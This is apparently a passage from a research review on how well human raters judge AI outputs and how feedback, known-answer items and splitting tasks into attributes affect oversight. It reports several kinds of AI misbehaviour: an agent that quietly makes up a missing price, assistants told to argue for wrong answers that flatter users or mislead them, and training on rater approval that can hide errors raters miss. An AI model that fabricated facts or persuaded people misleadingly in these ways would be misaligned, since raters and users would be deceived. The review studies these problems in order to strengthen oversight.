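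In the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price in six cases and made up an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the correct answer. Ticket prices also varied by day and by whether the visitors lived in Washington State, but only two people realised that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere. By contrast, only one of nine attempts to order a pizza went wrong. The aquarium task has more attributes that depend on one another, but it also involves arithmetic and missing information, so the comparison can't show which feature caused the errors.

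In their third study, the researchers tried to help raters by listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions next to the agent's record of what it had done. Another 12 people judged four finished tasks with this display and four with the ordinary one. They were right 77% of the time with the list (37 of 48 verdicts) and 73% without it (35 of 48). They accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, but their average confidence when they did so was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this, because a requirement got a tick whenever the agent recorded it as met. A separate question is whether raters do better if they judge each requirement themselves.

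*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) varied how easy errors were to see when programmers used an AI coding agent to write short Python functions. Some of the agent's code was correct, some failed the visible tests, and some passed those tests but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarizes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that the 36 participants were confident even when they missed these silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review earlier research and note that experienced developers also tend to assume code is correct if it passes its tests.

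People can similarly miss a failure when every step towards an answer looks reasonable. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent filtered the listings sensibly but did not choose the cheapest remaining car. A human rater recognised the failure only after reading an AI judge's explanation. Checking the chosen car alone would not have revealed the mistake, because whether it was the cheapest depended on the prices of the other cars.

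Length alone is a poor measure of how hard an output is to judge. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, argue that a short answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a longer one on a familiar subject may be easy to assess. They also expect checking to take more effort when more claims depend on one another. They argue from experience of research work and don't measure raters' accuracy.

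None of these studies isolates the effect of the number of interacting attributes on how accurately people judge AI outputs. To do that, researchers would have to keep length and the number of requirements constant and vary only how many requirements depend on each other, much as Halford and colleagues did with their graphs.

### How far the cue experiments apply

Without such a study, predictions about AI outputs have to rely partly on experiments with cards, graphs and simulated patients. Those experiments are relevant mainly because AI outputs also have many interacting attributes, which made the laboratory tasks hard. For example, the correct price of an aquarium visit depends on the visitors' ages, the day and where they live, and a line of code may be safe with one input and fail with another. Raters also make errors we would expect from the laboratory work, such as checking the parts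 of an answer without noticing that they don't fit together.

However, raters of AI outputs usually have to find the attributes themselves. This could help, since people in Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis were more accurate in large tasks when they found or estimated the attributes than when the experimenter supplied them. But an AI output contains only some of the relevant information, and the decisive fact may be missing. The aquarium raters needed to notice that a price was missing, which is harder than giving a visible price the right weight.

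Raters can also use tools and take their time. A programmer can run the code, and a travel agent can keep a list of the conditions. This should reduce the effect of limited working memory. But the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment had web access and 20 minutes per question, and still did no better than they would have by accepting every AI answer. In ordinary work, people may not take that long. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", where people who repeatedly have to authorise an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them.

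The biggest difference between judging AI outputs and most cue experiments is that raters can often check a result instead of predicting it. In most cue experiments, the attributes are only an imperfect guide to the answer, and people need many trials to learn how much weight to give each one. A rater judging a travel plan can look up the last train from Lisbon airport without knowing how arrival time affects the average plan. The timetable shows whether the traveler can catch the train, however many attributes interact. The hard part is knowing that the timetable is worth checking, and the programmers who missed silent defects seem to have failed at this step.

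The cue experiments should apply best to AI ratings when raters give an overall impression of quality that they can't check, such as when they score an essay or choose the more helpful of two long answers. They are less informative about outputs with a decisive test, such as a calculation that the rater can repeat. We can't assume in either case that raters of AI outputs will be as accurate as participants were in the laboratory.

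Unlike cards with circles and pointers, an AI output often comes with a fluent explanation supporting its answer. The fact-checking results show that such explanations can make people less accurate when the AI is wrong. Developers also train AI systems partly to win raters' approval, so the outputs are not a random sample and may contain a disproportionate number of errors that raters tend to miss.

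## Giving outcome feedback to people who judge AI

A rater who accepts a fluent but wrong explanation may be more careful after finding out that it was wrong. Suppose an AI system recommends the train into Lisbon for a client who lands at 00:30. The rater approves the plan, and the agency then points out that the last train had already left. The rater might learn something about the task (late arrivals require checking the timetable) and might also learn something about the AI system (it gets timetables wrong).

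A rater can learn either of these without the other. Someone who now checks timetables will catch the same mistake in a colleague's plan. Someone who has only become suspicious of the AI system will reject more of its plans, including good ones, and be no better at telling which are bad. Researchers have to test people on new cases without the AI's advice to find out whether they have learned the task. They can gauge how far people trust the AI by how often people follow it when they disagree with it. Many studies report only accuracy with the AI's help, which depends on both skill at the task and trust in the AI.

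### Human–AI synergy with and without feedback

A person and an AI system achieve synergy when they do better together than either does alone. Suppose a rater judges 70% of plans correctly, an AI checker 80%, and the rater with the checker's advice 77%. The advice helps the rater, but there is no synergy because the checker alone is more accurate.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 such comparisons from 74 studies. The average synergy was −0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Working together helped when people alone were better than the AI alone, and hurt when the AI was better. Most of those studies used older kinds of AI, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern for generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by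 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, average synergy was −0.35.

People might do badly with AI advice because experimenters give them no chance to learn when to take it. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the original 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (released December 2025, revised August 2026). In the typical study, people made about 30 judgements in a single session, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any condition, on tasks such as predicting reoffending, screening baggage and classifying reviews. None of the 10 compared people doing the same task with and without feedback.

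Berger and colleagues therefore compared different studies with one another. The table gives their estimates of synergy in standard deviations.

| Conditions | Comparisons | Synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

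The last two rows cover only conditions in which the AI explained its answers, where synergy was 0.60 higher with feedback than without (interval 0 to 0.94). Across all conditions the difference was 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69), and feedback made no detectable difference where the AI gave no explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, and so learn how much to rely on it. This would fit the fact-checking experiments by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, in which raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict accepted the verdict when it was wrong.

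But both intervals for conditions with feedback include zero, so we can't be confident that people and AI achieved synergy even with feedback. Only four of the ten studies with feedback also gave explanations, so one or two unusual studies could account for much of the largest difference.

The comparison is also correlational. If researchers who gave feedback tended to choose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, their studies would have had better results even without feedback, because synergy is easier to achieve when each has something to add. Berger and colleagues added each of the original meta-analysis's explanatory factors to their model in turn, and the direction of the results stayed the same all 12 times. This makes those factors a less likely explanation, but factors that nobody recorded could still account for the difference.

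However, the analysis may underestimate what people can learn, because most studies reported average performance over the whole session, including early judgements made before people had seen many outcomes. In the three datasets where Berger and colleagues could follow people from trial to trial, participants learned to side with the better-performing AI only when the task gave them informative signals.

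### Speed dating and the weight of advice

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) describes two online experiments that varied outcome feedback at random and were published in full in 2024. In them, 1,511 people estimated how likely it was that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first judged 12 couples on their own. Then they went through the same couples again, saw an AI model's estimate for each and revised their own. In half of the conditions, people learned after each revision what the couple had actually decided.

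The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%, a final estimate of 50% gives a weight of 0.5. A final estimate of 75% gives a weight of 1.75, which Ahn and colleagues call overshooting. A final estimate of 30% gives a weight of −0.5, which they call contradicting.

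Feedback reliably increased trust in the AI, while explanations of how the model worked did not. Feedback had only a modest effect on accuracy. It led people to overshoot and to contradict the AI more often, and both made them less accurate because the AI was better at the task than they were. People who followed the AI and then learned that their own first estimate was closer trusted it much less on later couples, and often moved their estimates away from the AI's.

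This mistake is understandable when the outcome is yes or no. If the AI gives a 60% chance that a couple will meet again and they don't, a person who said 40% was closer that time, even if 60% was the better estimate. Ten couples are too few to average out such luck.

The experiment measured trust directly, but it couldn't show whether feedback made people better at the task, because they made all their unaided estimates before they saw the first outcome.

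### Assistants that are always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reported a more severe test of trust. Students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The students got about half right, as they would have by guessing.

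Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, for up to five minutes per question. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four rounds, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The fifth round used a question the student was unsure about, and the model always argued against the student's answer.

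In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every round. In the second, 128 students followed the same procedure but never learned the answers. The table shows how many adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth round.

| Assistant's record in rounds 1–4 | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
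| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, an assistant that had always been right was 34 percentage points more persuasive than one that had always been wrong, compared with a difference of one point without feedback. Students who had just seen the assistant fail four times in a row still followed it 61% of the time. They were unsure of their own answers. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students would have switched by chance, so feedback removed a good part of the assistant's influence but not all of it.

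The two experiments took place at different times, so the students might have differed in other ways. In a third experiment, with 420 students, the researchers assigned feedback at random and made the assistant's job harder. In the last round it argued against an answer that was correct and of which the student was, on average, 95% confident. Among students who talked with the assistant, these shares gave up their correct answer:

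| Assistant's record in rounds 1–4 | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, a good record made the assistant 46 points more persuasive than a bad one. Without feedback, the assistant with the bad record was 10 points more persuasive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Students without feedback noticed some of the assistant's errors. In the early rounds of the second experiment, when an assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Yet by the last round they trusted both assistants equally. They seem to have doubted individual answers without concluding that the assistant giving them was unreliable.

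More experience without feedback may not help. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people each made 160 judgments about whether the person in a photograph was over 21. They received AI recommendations but no explicit feedback, and their responses to the AI followed the same broad pattern when the researchers split the data by round.

Jones and colleagues measured trust rather than skill at the task. Each round had a new question, and knowing the answer to a question about billiard balls hardly helps with one about probability. The students also had no financial reason to be accurate, couldn't look anything up and interacted with the assistant only five times. A professional rater with a browser would probably do better than these students, though the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study had a browser and still became more confident in wrong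 answers.

### Two advisers and a late score

When several AI systems contribute to a result, the rater also has to work out which one to trust less. Parakh and Feigh studied this with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026). Each of 26 players commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence, and another recommended how many to send on the attack. The player had 30 seconds to decide, and saw a final score at the end of the game.

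Neither adviser's strategy was the best one. The timing of the defence mattered most. Players scored more when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser favoured sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. The timing of the attack, which was the attack adviser's part of the plan, mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players often delayed their attack and kept their defence as it was, even though changing the defence would have helped more.

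Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong adviser. The players' actions fit that interpretation, but the study measured changes in strategy, which could reflect beliefs about the game as well as trust in the advisers. For example, a player might have delayed the attack to keep aircraft in reserve, without blaming anyone. The researchers also assigned the strategy labels themselves. No group received feedback after each decision, and players could see a running score during play. The study therefore shows that people can draw the wrong lesson from a result that follows many decisions, but not how much of the problem came from the delay in feedback.

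The same problem would arise if one AI system had chosen the flight in the Lisbon plan and another had chosen the hotel. The client complained about a night at the airport, and the hotel was unreachable only because of the flight, so the rater could reasonably blame either system or both.

### Trust learned on easy cases

Feedback is easiest to give on cases whose answers are easy to establish, and an AI system may be much more reliable on those than on the rest. Suppose an AI checker and a rater have these chances of judging a plan correctly:

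| | AI checker | Rater alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simple plans | 95% | 85% |
| Complicated plans | 60% | 70% |

The agency gives the rater feedback on 100 plans, of which 90 are simple. The checker is right about 92 times and the rater about 84 times, so the rater concludes that the checker is better and starts to accept all its verdicts. If half the plans in the agency's real work are complicated, the rater will then be right 77.5% of the time, the same as without the checker. The rater would be right 82.5% of the time by accepting the checker's verdicts only on simple plans.

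The rater could in principle have learned this from the feedback. But out of ten complicated plans, the checker would judge about six correctly and the rater about seven, and chance could easily reverse that order. The agency would need many more complicated plans, which are the ones it finds hardest to check.

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the researchers arranged for the assistant to be wrong in the last round whatever its record. Students with feedback had good reason to trust an assistant that had been right four times, and 67% of them let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those without feedback. Feedback had the opposite effect when the assistant had a bad record. Averaging the two groups equally, 56% of students with feedback kept their correct answer, compared with 57% of those without. Because the last answer was always wrong by design,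 the experiment does not measure how often feedback misleads people in practice. It does show that better-informed trust improves accuracy only if the record predicts the next case.

What people learn about the task may carry over better, since a timetable is worth checking in a complicated plan too. But in Edgell's 1983 experiment, people who had practised while only one attribute mattered were later worse at learning to use a combination of attributes.

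### When nobody has the answer

Scalable oversight concerns tasks that people can't reliably judge unaided. The agency needs the rater because it doesn't have the correct verdict on every plan, and it can't give feedback on a plan if nobody can establish the verdict. Feedback is therefore possible on only some plans, and its value depends on how well the rater can apply the lessons to the others.

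Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe an experimental design that could test this. In "sandwiching", researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only assess the results at the end. The aim is to find methods that work the first time without expert assessment, because there may be no experts able to assess more capable systems. Researchers could train half of the participants with feedback on easier cases, then use the experts' assessments to see whether that half does better than the other on harder cases. None of the experiments on trust described above did this.

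In the meantime, an organisation that wants to give its raters feedback has to get correct answers from somewhere.

### Known-answer items

Known-answer items, often called "gold" items in labelling projects, are cases with established correct answers that an organisation places among a rater's ordinary work. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), workers marked the names of diseases in 593 summaries of medical papers. They began with four known-answer items, and another 60 were scattered among the rest. After each of these 64, workers saw how their answers compared with the experts'. For the other 529, they saw only how far they agreed with other workers.

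Organisations can also show workers which items are tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes a system with one openly marked test item for every four questions. If workers' accuracy falls too low, the system warns them to reread the instructions, then blocks them if they don't improve.

The best evidence that such feedback teaches people comes from a task without AI. Martynov, Garimella and West (2020, *Human biases in body measurement estimation*) asked online workers to guess people's weight and height from photographs. In one version, workers saw the true values after each guess. Their typical errors were 10.4 kg and 6.5 cm, compared with 11.4 kg and 7.0 cm for workers without feedback. Errors shrank as workers received more feedback, while workers without it showed no improvement. There was no adviser to trust or distrust,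 so the gain was in skill at the task.

Feedback reduced the error in weight guesses by a small amount, about 9%. The error in the average guess for each photograph fell by a similar proportion, from 8.8 to 8.1 kg, but with wide margins of uncertainty. Everyone in the feedback version saw the correct answer after every guess. Martynov and colleagues point out that doing this in practice would defeat the purpose of asking workers. They suggest using a few known cases to teach workers early on, but didn't test whether a few would be enough.

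Known-answer items give immediate feedback, but most of the work is in preparing them. If an expert needs an hour to establish the right answer for a complicated plan, 60 items take 60 hours, or two hours per rater if the agency uses the same items for 30 raters. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends the method mainly for tasks with strictly defined answers, and warns that finding enough items with enough variety to represent the real data takes a good deal of time. Without that variety, raters may learn the peculiarities of the examples. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* cites earlier work in which the choice of training examples biased workers.

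A quiz with only a few items is also a weak test of a rater. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), people who evaluated AI-generated comments on stories first had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had assessed. If each story had needed only one verdict, someone who was right 60% of the time would have had about a 22% chance of getting all three right. The researchers also checked the evaluators after every batch and had other people redo about 360 responses.

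An item based on last year's AI output can still teach raters to check timetables, but it teaches them about the mistakes of last year's system. The agency would have to keep making new items to show raters how far to trust the current system.

### Expert checks on real work

An organisation can ask experts to check a sample of the outputs that raters have just judged, instead of preparing items in advance. These outputs come from the current AI system and mix of work, so raters can learn about both the task and the system. The sample should be random and include rejected outputs.

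Each check takes expert time and helps only the people who judged that output. If a check takes an hour and 5% of the plans contain a serious error, 100 hours of checking will reveal about five flawed plans, which gives the raters very few failures to learn from. Experts could find more by concentrating on plans that look doubtful, but the raters would then get a distorted idea of how often the system fails.

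In *TofuEval* (2024), people judged AI-written summaries of conversations and explained their verdicts. From the explanations, the researchers could tell whether a mistake came from the person's reasoning or from unclear guidelines, and respond to it. After further training, agreement on three of the judgements rose from 0.1 to 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is still low, and agreement doesn't measure accuracy. Feedback from judges can also help the organisers. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), they used regular conversations with an in-house team to improve the instructions for outside workers they couldn't contact directly.

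Such training seems uncommon, or at least people seldom write about it. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019) examined machine-learning papers that relied on human labels, and only about 15% mentioned any training in which labellers could get feedback.

A model can extend a small number of expert checks to more cases. *LabelAId* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that warns volunteers when they are probably mislabelling obstacles on pavements. It learns mostly from rules of thumb and volunteers' behaviour, and needs as few as 50 expert-checked labels for fine-tuning. In a study with 34 people, the warnings raised the precision of the labels, meaning the share that were right, by 19.2%. The warnings appeared during the work, so the gain may reflect immediate corrections more than lasting skill. The feedback is also only an inference, so if a similar model missed the same errors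 as the AI system that wrote the travel plans, raters would learn to miss them too.

All of this requires an expert who can tell whether an output is right. Checking a long mathematical argument or a large program may take an expert days, and the expert may be as easily persuaded as the rater.

### Deliberately inserted errors

An agency can also take a good plan and spoil it, for example by moving the flight to 00:30 and leaving the hotel in town. Because it already knows the plan is bad, it can give feedback immediately and with little effort. Friedman and colleagues made their test items similarly, by changing only the conclusions of AI answers. The agency has to start from a plan it knows to be good and make sure no spoiled plan reaches a client.

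Inserted errors can provide an estimate of how many genuine errors raters miss. Suppose a rater finds 16 of 20 inserted errors and 40 genuine ones. If genuine errors are equally easy to find, the rater found 80% of them, so there were 50 and the rater missed 10. But if the rater finds only 40% of genuine errors, there were 100 and the rater missed 60. The rater finds the same number of errors in both cases, so telling them apart requires a separate check.

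The second possibility is serious for AI outputs, because people insert errors they can think of, while training an AI system on raters' approval may leave the errors raters don't notice. A rater who becomes good at spotting clumsy alterations may feel able to spot subtle ones. Inserted errors are also poor evidence of how far to trust the AI system, because it didn't make them. If the agency inserts errors into a third of the plans without telling raters, they will think the system is far less reliable than it is.

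### Later real-world results

Sometimes later events show whether the AI's work was good, as when the client gets stranded or the program crashes. These outcomes come from real cases, including some that no expert could have judged at the time, and may cost little to collect. But they often come late or not at all. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), people made eight decisions with AI advice and never learned whether they were right. The researchers withheld feedback to imitate professional settings where it is missing or much delayed.

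Jones and colleagues list several reasons why results may not help. It can take a long time to find out whether financial or career advice was right. A failed job application has many possible causes besides the assistant's advice. Some historical or political questions never get a decisive answer. These conditions make a learning environment wicked. The players in the naval game had trouble even when the score came within minutes.

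Outcome feedback can also mislead raters when faults rarely cause visible failures. Suppose a rater approves 1,000 pieces of AI-written code, of which ten contain a serious fault, and each fault has a 20% chance of causing a visible failure within a year. On average, the rater will hear about two of them. The other eight will look like successes, and the rater will learn to treat such code as safe. Waiting for the outcome is also unacceptable when a fault could do great harm.

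By the time a result arrives, the developer may have replaced the AI system. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and colleagues ran their fourth experiment, so they used GPT-5 instead. On the same questions, the new model flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the old one. But when it argued for a wrong answer, it made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for the old one. A rater who had learned to distrust flattery would have had much less warning from the new model.

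## Dividing a judgement into separate attributes

Outcome feedback requires knowing the correct answers, and what raters learn about one AI system may not hold for the next. The agency could instead ask its raters to judge one attribute at a time, so that nobody has to keep the whole plan in mind. A fixed rule would then combine their answers into a verdict.

Dividing the judgement works well for cost. Suppose one rater looks up the flights (£310), another the hotel (£540) and a third the transfers (£70). Each price seems reasonable, but the total is £920 and the client has £900. A program that adds the three prices will detect the overspend every time, as long as the raters report amounts and not just "reasonable".

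In the plan with the midnight arrival, the flight is cheap and within the client's dates, the hotel is quiet and near the old town, and the train from the airport to the hotel is cheap. Each part passes on its own, but the plan deserves only 20 points out of 100 because the last train leaves before the flight lands. No rater made a mistake, but the problem is the combination of arrival time and hotel, and no rater was responsible for both.

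The agency could fix this by asking one rater a broader question, such as whether the client can get from this flight to this hotel, or by writing the condition into the rule. Either way, someone has to know about the interaction beforehand. Asking about every pair of ten attributes would take 45 extra questions and could still miss an interaction among three. Broader questions also help only if the attributes interact in small groups. People struggle with more than about four interacting attributes, so a question covering six that all depend on one another would be too hard.

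### A rule built from the rater's own judgements

A rule for combining attributes needs weights. The agency can estimate them by fitting the second lens model regression to a rater's past scores, then use the resulting formula to score new plans. Psychologists call this formula a bootstrapping model. Building one requires only the rater's judgements, so the agency doesn't need to know the correct scores.

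A formula that models a rater's judgements in simplified form is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy in the lens model is G·Re. In Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis, this averaged 0.64, while the raters' accuracy averaged 0.55.

The formula does better because much of what it leaves out is random. A regression over a hundred plans largely averages out a rater's day-to-day swings and keeps the weights. But it also discards anything useful the rater knows that a weighted sum can't express. It follows from the lens model equation that

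gain = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

With the mean values from the meta-analysis, replacing the rater with the formula raises accuracy by 0.13 by removing inconsistency and lowers it by 0.02 by losing the rater's other knowledge. C would have to be about 0.35 for the rater to be as accurate as the formula, but its mean was only 0.05.

The gain was smaller in tasks where C was higher:

| Tasks | Mean C | Mean gain from the formula |
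|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| People with some training | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Experts | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Experimenter supplied the attributes | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Participants found or estimated them | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| No redundancy | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| High redundancy | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Experts gained almost nothing from the formula. Practice also reduced the gain, once Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for other differences between tasks. They suggest that expertise lets people use non-linear knowledge that a linear model can't capture. They also suggest that when people have to find or estimate the attributes, doing this well may matter more than how they combine them.

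For the flight and the hotel, the formula would cut a perfect rater's achievement from 1 to 0.62. This is because the regression doesn't distinguish the rater's knowledge of the last train from inconsistency, so it removes both.

The meta-analysis has two other limitations. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the formulas' accuracy from existing results, and they point out that only new cases can properly test such a model. Also, the experimenter supplied the attribute values in most of the tasks, so the meta-analysis provides good evidence for combining attributes by rule, but little evidence about whether people judge an attribute better when they see it alone.

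### One attribute of many cases

If four raters share 100 plans, each could judge four attributes of 25 plans or one attribute of all 100. Each rater makes 100 judgements either way, but in the second arrangement each sees the full range of one attribute, such as hotels or fares. *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation* (Wang, Baharav and colleagues, 2022) examined this choice for hiring and university admissions, calling the first arrangement holistic allocation and the second segmented allocation.

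They expected segmented allocation to improve calibration, by which they mean knowing how a case compares with all the others. To test this, they told 200 online workers that 1,000 job applicants had scores between 0 and 300. Half of the workers then saw five of the scores and half saw 20, all between 200 and 300. The workers judged which fifth of the applicants each score belonged to.

Workers who saw five scores were wrong by 1.14 fifths on average, and those who saw 20 by 0.84. The first group did only slightly better than if they had always chosen the middle fifth, which would give an average error of 1.2. Workers who saw 20 scores could go back and change earlier answers, which helped, but their final answers were still off by an average of 0.95 on the first five scores, compared with 0.74 on the last five.

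The experiment shows that seeing more cases helps people judge where each one stands. It doesn't fully compare the two arrangements, because every applicant had only one attribute and nobody judged a whole application.

Wang and colleagues used simulations and mathematics to study two other differences. One is that a rater who sees the whole case can stop early. If the flights alone cost £950, that rater needn't read about the hotel, whereas separate raters working at the same time would check everything. In a simulation with 200 applicants and two attributes, evaluators could skip the second attribute for many weak applicants and lose little accuracy, as long as the two were highly correlated.

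The two arrangements also differ in how a biased rater affects the result. Suppose a plan with a budget airline deserves 80 points on each of two attributes, but one of the two raters gives every such plan zero. If each rater judges whole plans, this plan averages 80 or 0, depending on who judges it, so it would win half the time against a rival that deserves either 50 or 30 on both attributes. If each rater judges one attribute, the plan always averages 40, so it would always lose to the rival that deserves 50 and always beat the one that deserves 30. Neither arrangement was always better in their analysis of bias either.

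They recommend segmented allocation only when evaluators can judge the attributes independently. Teachers can divide an exam by question, for example, but a reviewer of a scientific paper has to read all of it.

### Medical answers, sentence by sentence

Raters of AI outputs can also divide an answer into sentences. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) asked six physicians to rate answers to 100 patient questions. Each question had three answers, one from a physician and two from AI models. Three of the six rated each answer, both as a whole and by judging up to six of its sentences one at a time. The table shows how much they agreed, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The ranges reflect two ways of scoring the sentence ratings.

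| Quality | Whole answer | Separate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| Communication of risks | 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.43 |

Bologna and colleagues suggest that a physician can check a fact within one sentence but often needs several sentences to judge relevance. Risks are difficult to judge because the physician has to notice what is missing. Similarly, a rater could check "The hotel is ten minutes from the old town" on its own, but would have to read the whole Lisbon plan to notice that it doesn't mention the last train.

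These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and they don't allow for how common each rating is. If nearly every sentence is correct, physicians who hardly read them will still agree on most ratings.

Judging an answer sentence by sentence took 460 seconds on average, compared with 239 for judging it as a whole. Ratings based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six, so the researchers recommend rating a sample of sentences to save time. This is reasonable for comparing AI systems over many answers, but risky for approving a single answer. If one of an answer's eight sentences is wrong, a random sample of three will miss it five times in eight.

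### Attributes missing from the list

A rule can't use an attribute that nobody thought to include. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) may show this problem in reward models, which are trained to predict people's ratings. The study used about 5,000 AI-generated images, each rated by nine people. One model learned to predict the overall rating directly. Others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether an image was photorealistic or showed the requested objects, and then combined these predictions in a weighted sum.

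The direct model predicted people's ratings of new images better than the model that used separate attribute scores. Separate scores did help in a second, artificial task, where the researchers knew which attributes mattered. One plausible reason for the first result is therefore that the scores left out an attribute that mattered, though a weighted sum would also miss interactions between attributes. Another AI model supplied the attribute scores, so the experiments don't show how well people would have judged the attributes.

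### Two answers or many subtasks

If nobody has listed the attributes, an AI system can try to divide the question into parts. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 122 questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The questions covered web research, reading comprehension, science, reasoning and deception by AI assistants.

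Some people answered without help. Others saw the model's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each. In a third condition, the model divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered them. People helped with the subtasks on which the model had low confidence, about a fifth of the total, and the model then combined all the results into a final answer.

The table gives the share of individual answers that were correct. The last two rows combine the results for separate sets of questions.

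| Questions | Unaided | Two AI answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 122 | 28% | 38% | 26% |
| 17 on deception | 51% | 69% | 0% |
| The other 105 | 25% | 33% | 31% |

The AI alone answered 38% of the 122 questions correctly, the same share as people who saw its two answers. Those people improved by 17 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and by 5 points on the ones it got wrong, though the 5-point gain could easily be due to chance. They also tended to favour the first answer, even when the second was correct. Narrowing the choice therefore seems to have helped mainly by passing on the AI's correct answers.

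The result for subtasks on deception is remarkable because each question was whether an AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious, and guessing would be right half the time. Xu and colleagues found that the model had based the subtasks on the subject of the conversation. If the assistant was giving gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening, not whether the assistant was acting suspiciously. As in the Lisbon problem, people could answer every subtask correctly and still not answer the main question.

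Subtasks seem to have helped people most with web research, where the share of correct answers rose from 32% to 49% and people received nearly half of the subtasks. In reading comprehension, the share rose from 35% to 54%, but people received only 0.5% of the subtasks, so nearly all of the improvement came from the AI. In graduate-level science, the share fell from 36% to 17%.

Each of these comparisons covers only 12 to 20 questions, and different people took part in each condition. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants saw the AI's answers to the subtasks, so its results don't establish whether subtasks reduce overreliance.

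### Advice in two parts

An AI system can also divide its advice and leave the person to combine the parts. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were reasonably priced. Each person judged 16 cars from photographs and specifications, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Half saw only the model's overall verdict. The others also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications.

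People followed the overall advice more often when they also saw the separate verdicts, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers had hoped the verdicts would help people notice wrong advice. People accepted correct advice 74.7% of the time with the verdicts and 69.8% without them, and rejected wrong advice 35.8% of the time with them and 41.9% without. Overall accuracy was about two points higher with the verdicts, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

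The change came entirely from cases where the two parts agreed:

| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Parts agreed: accepted correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Parts agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Parts disagreed: accepted correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Parts disagreed: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

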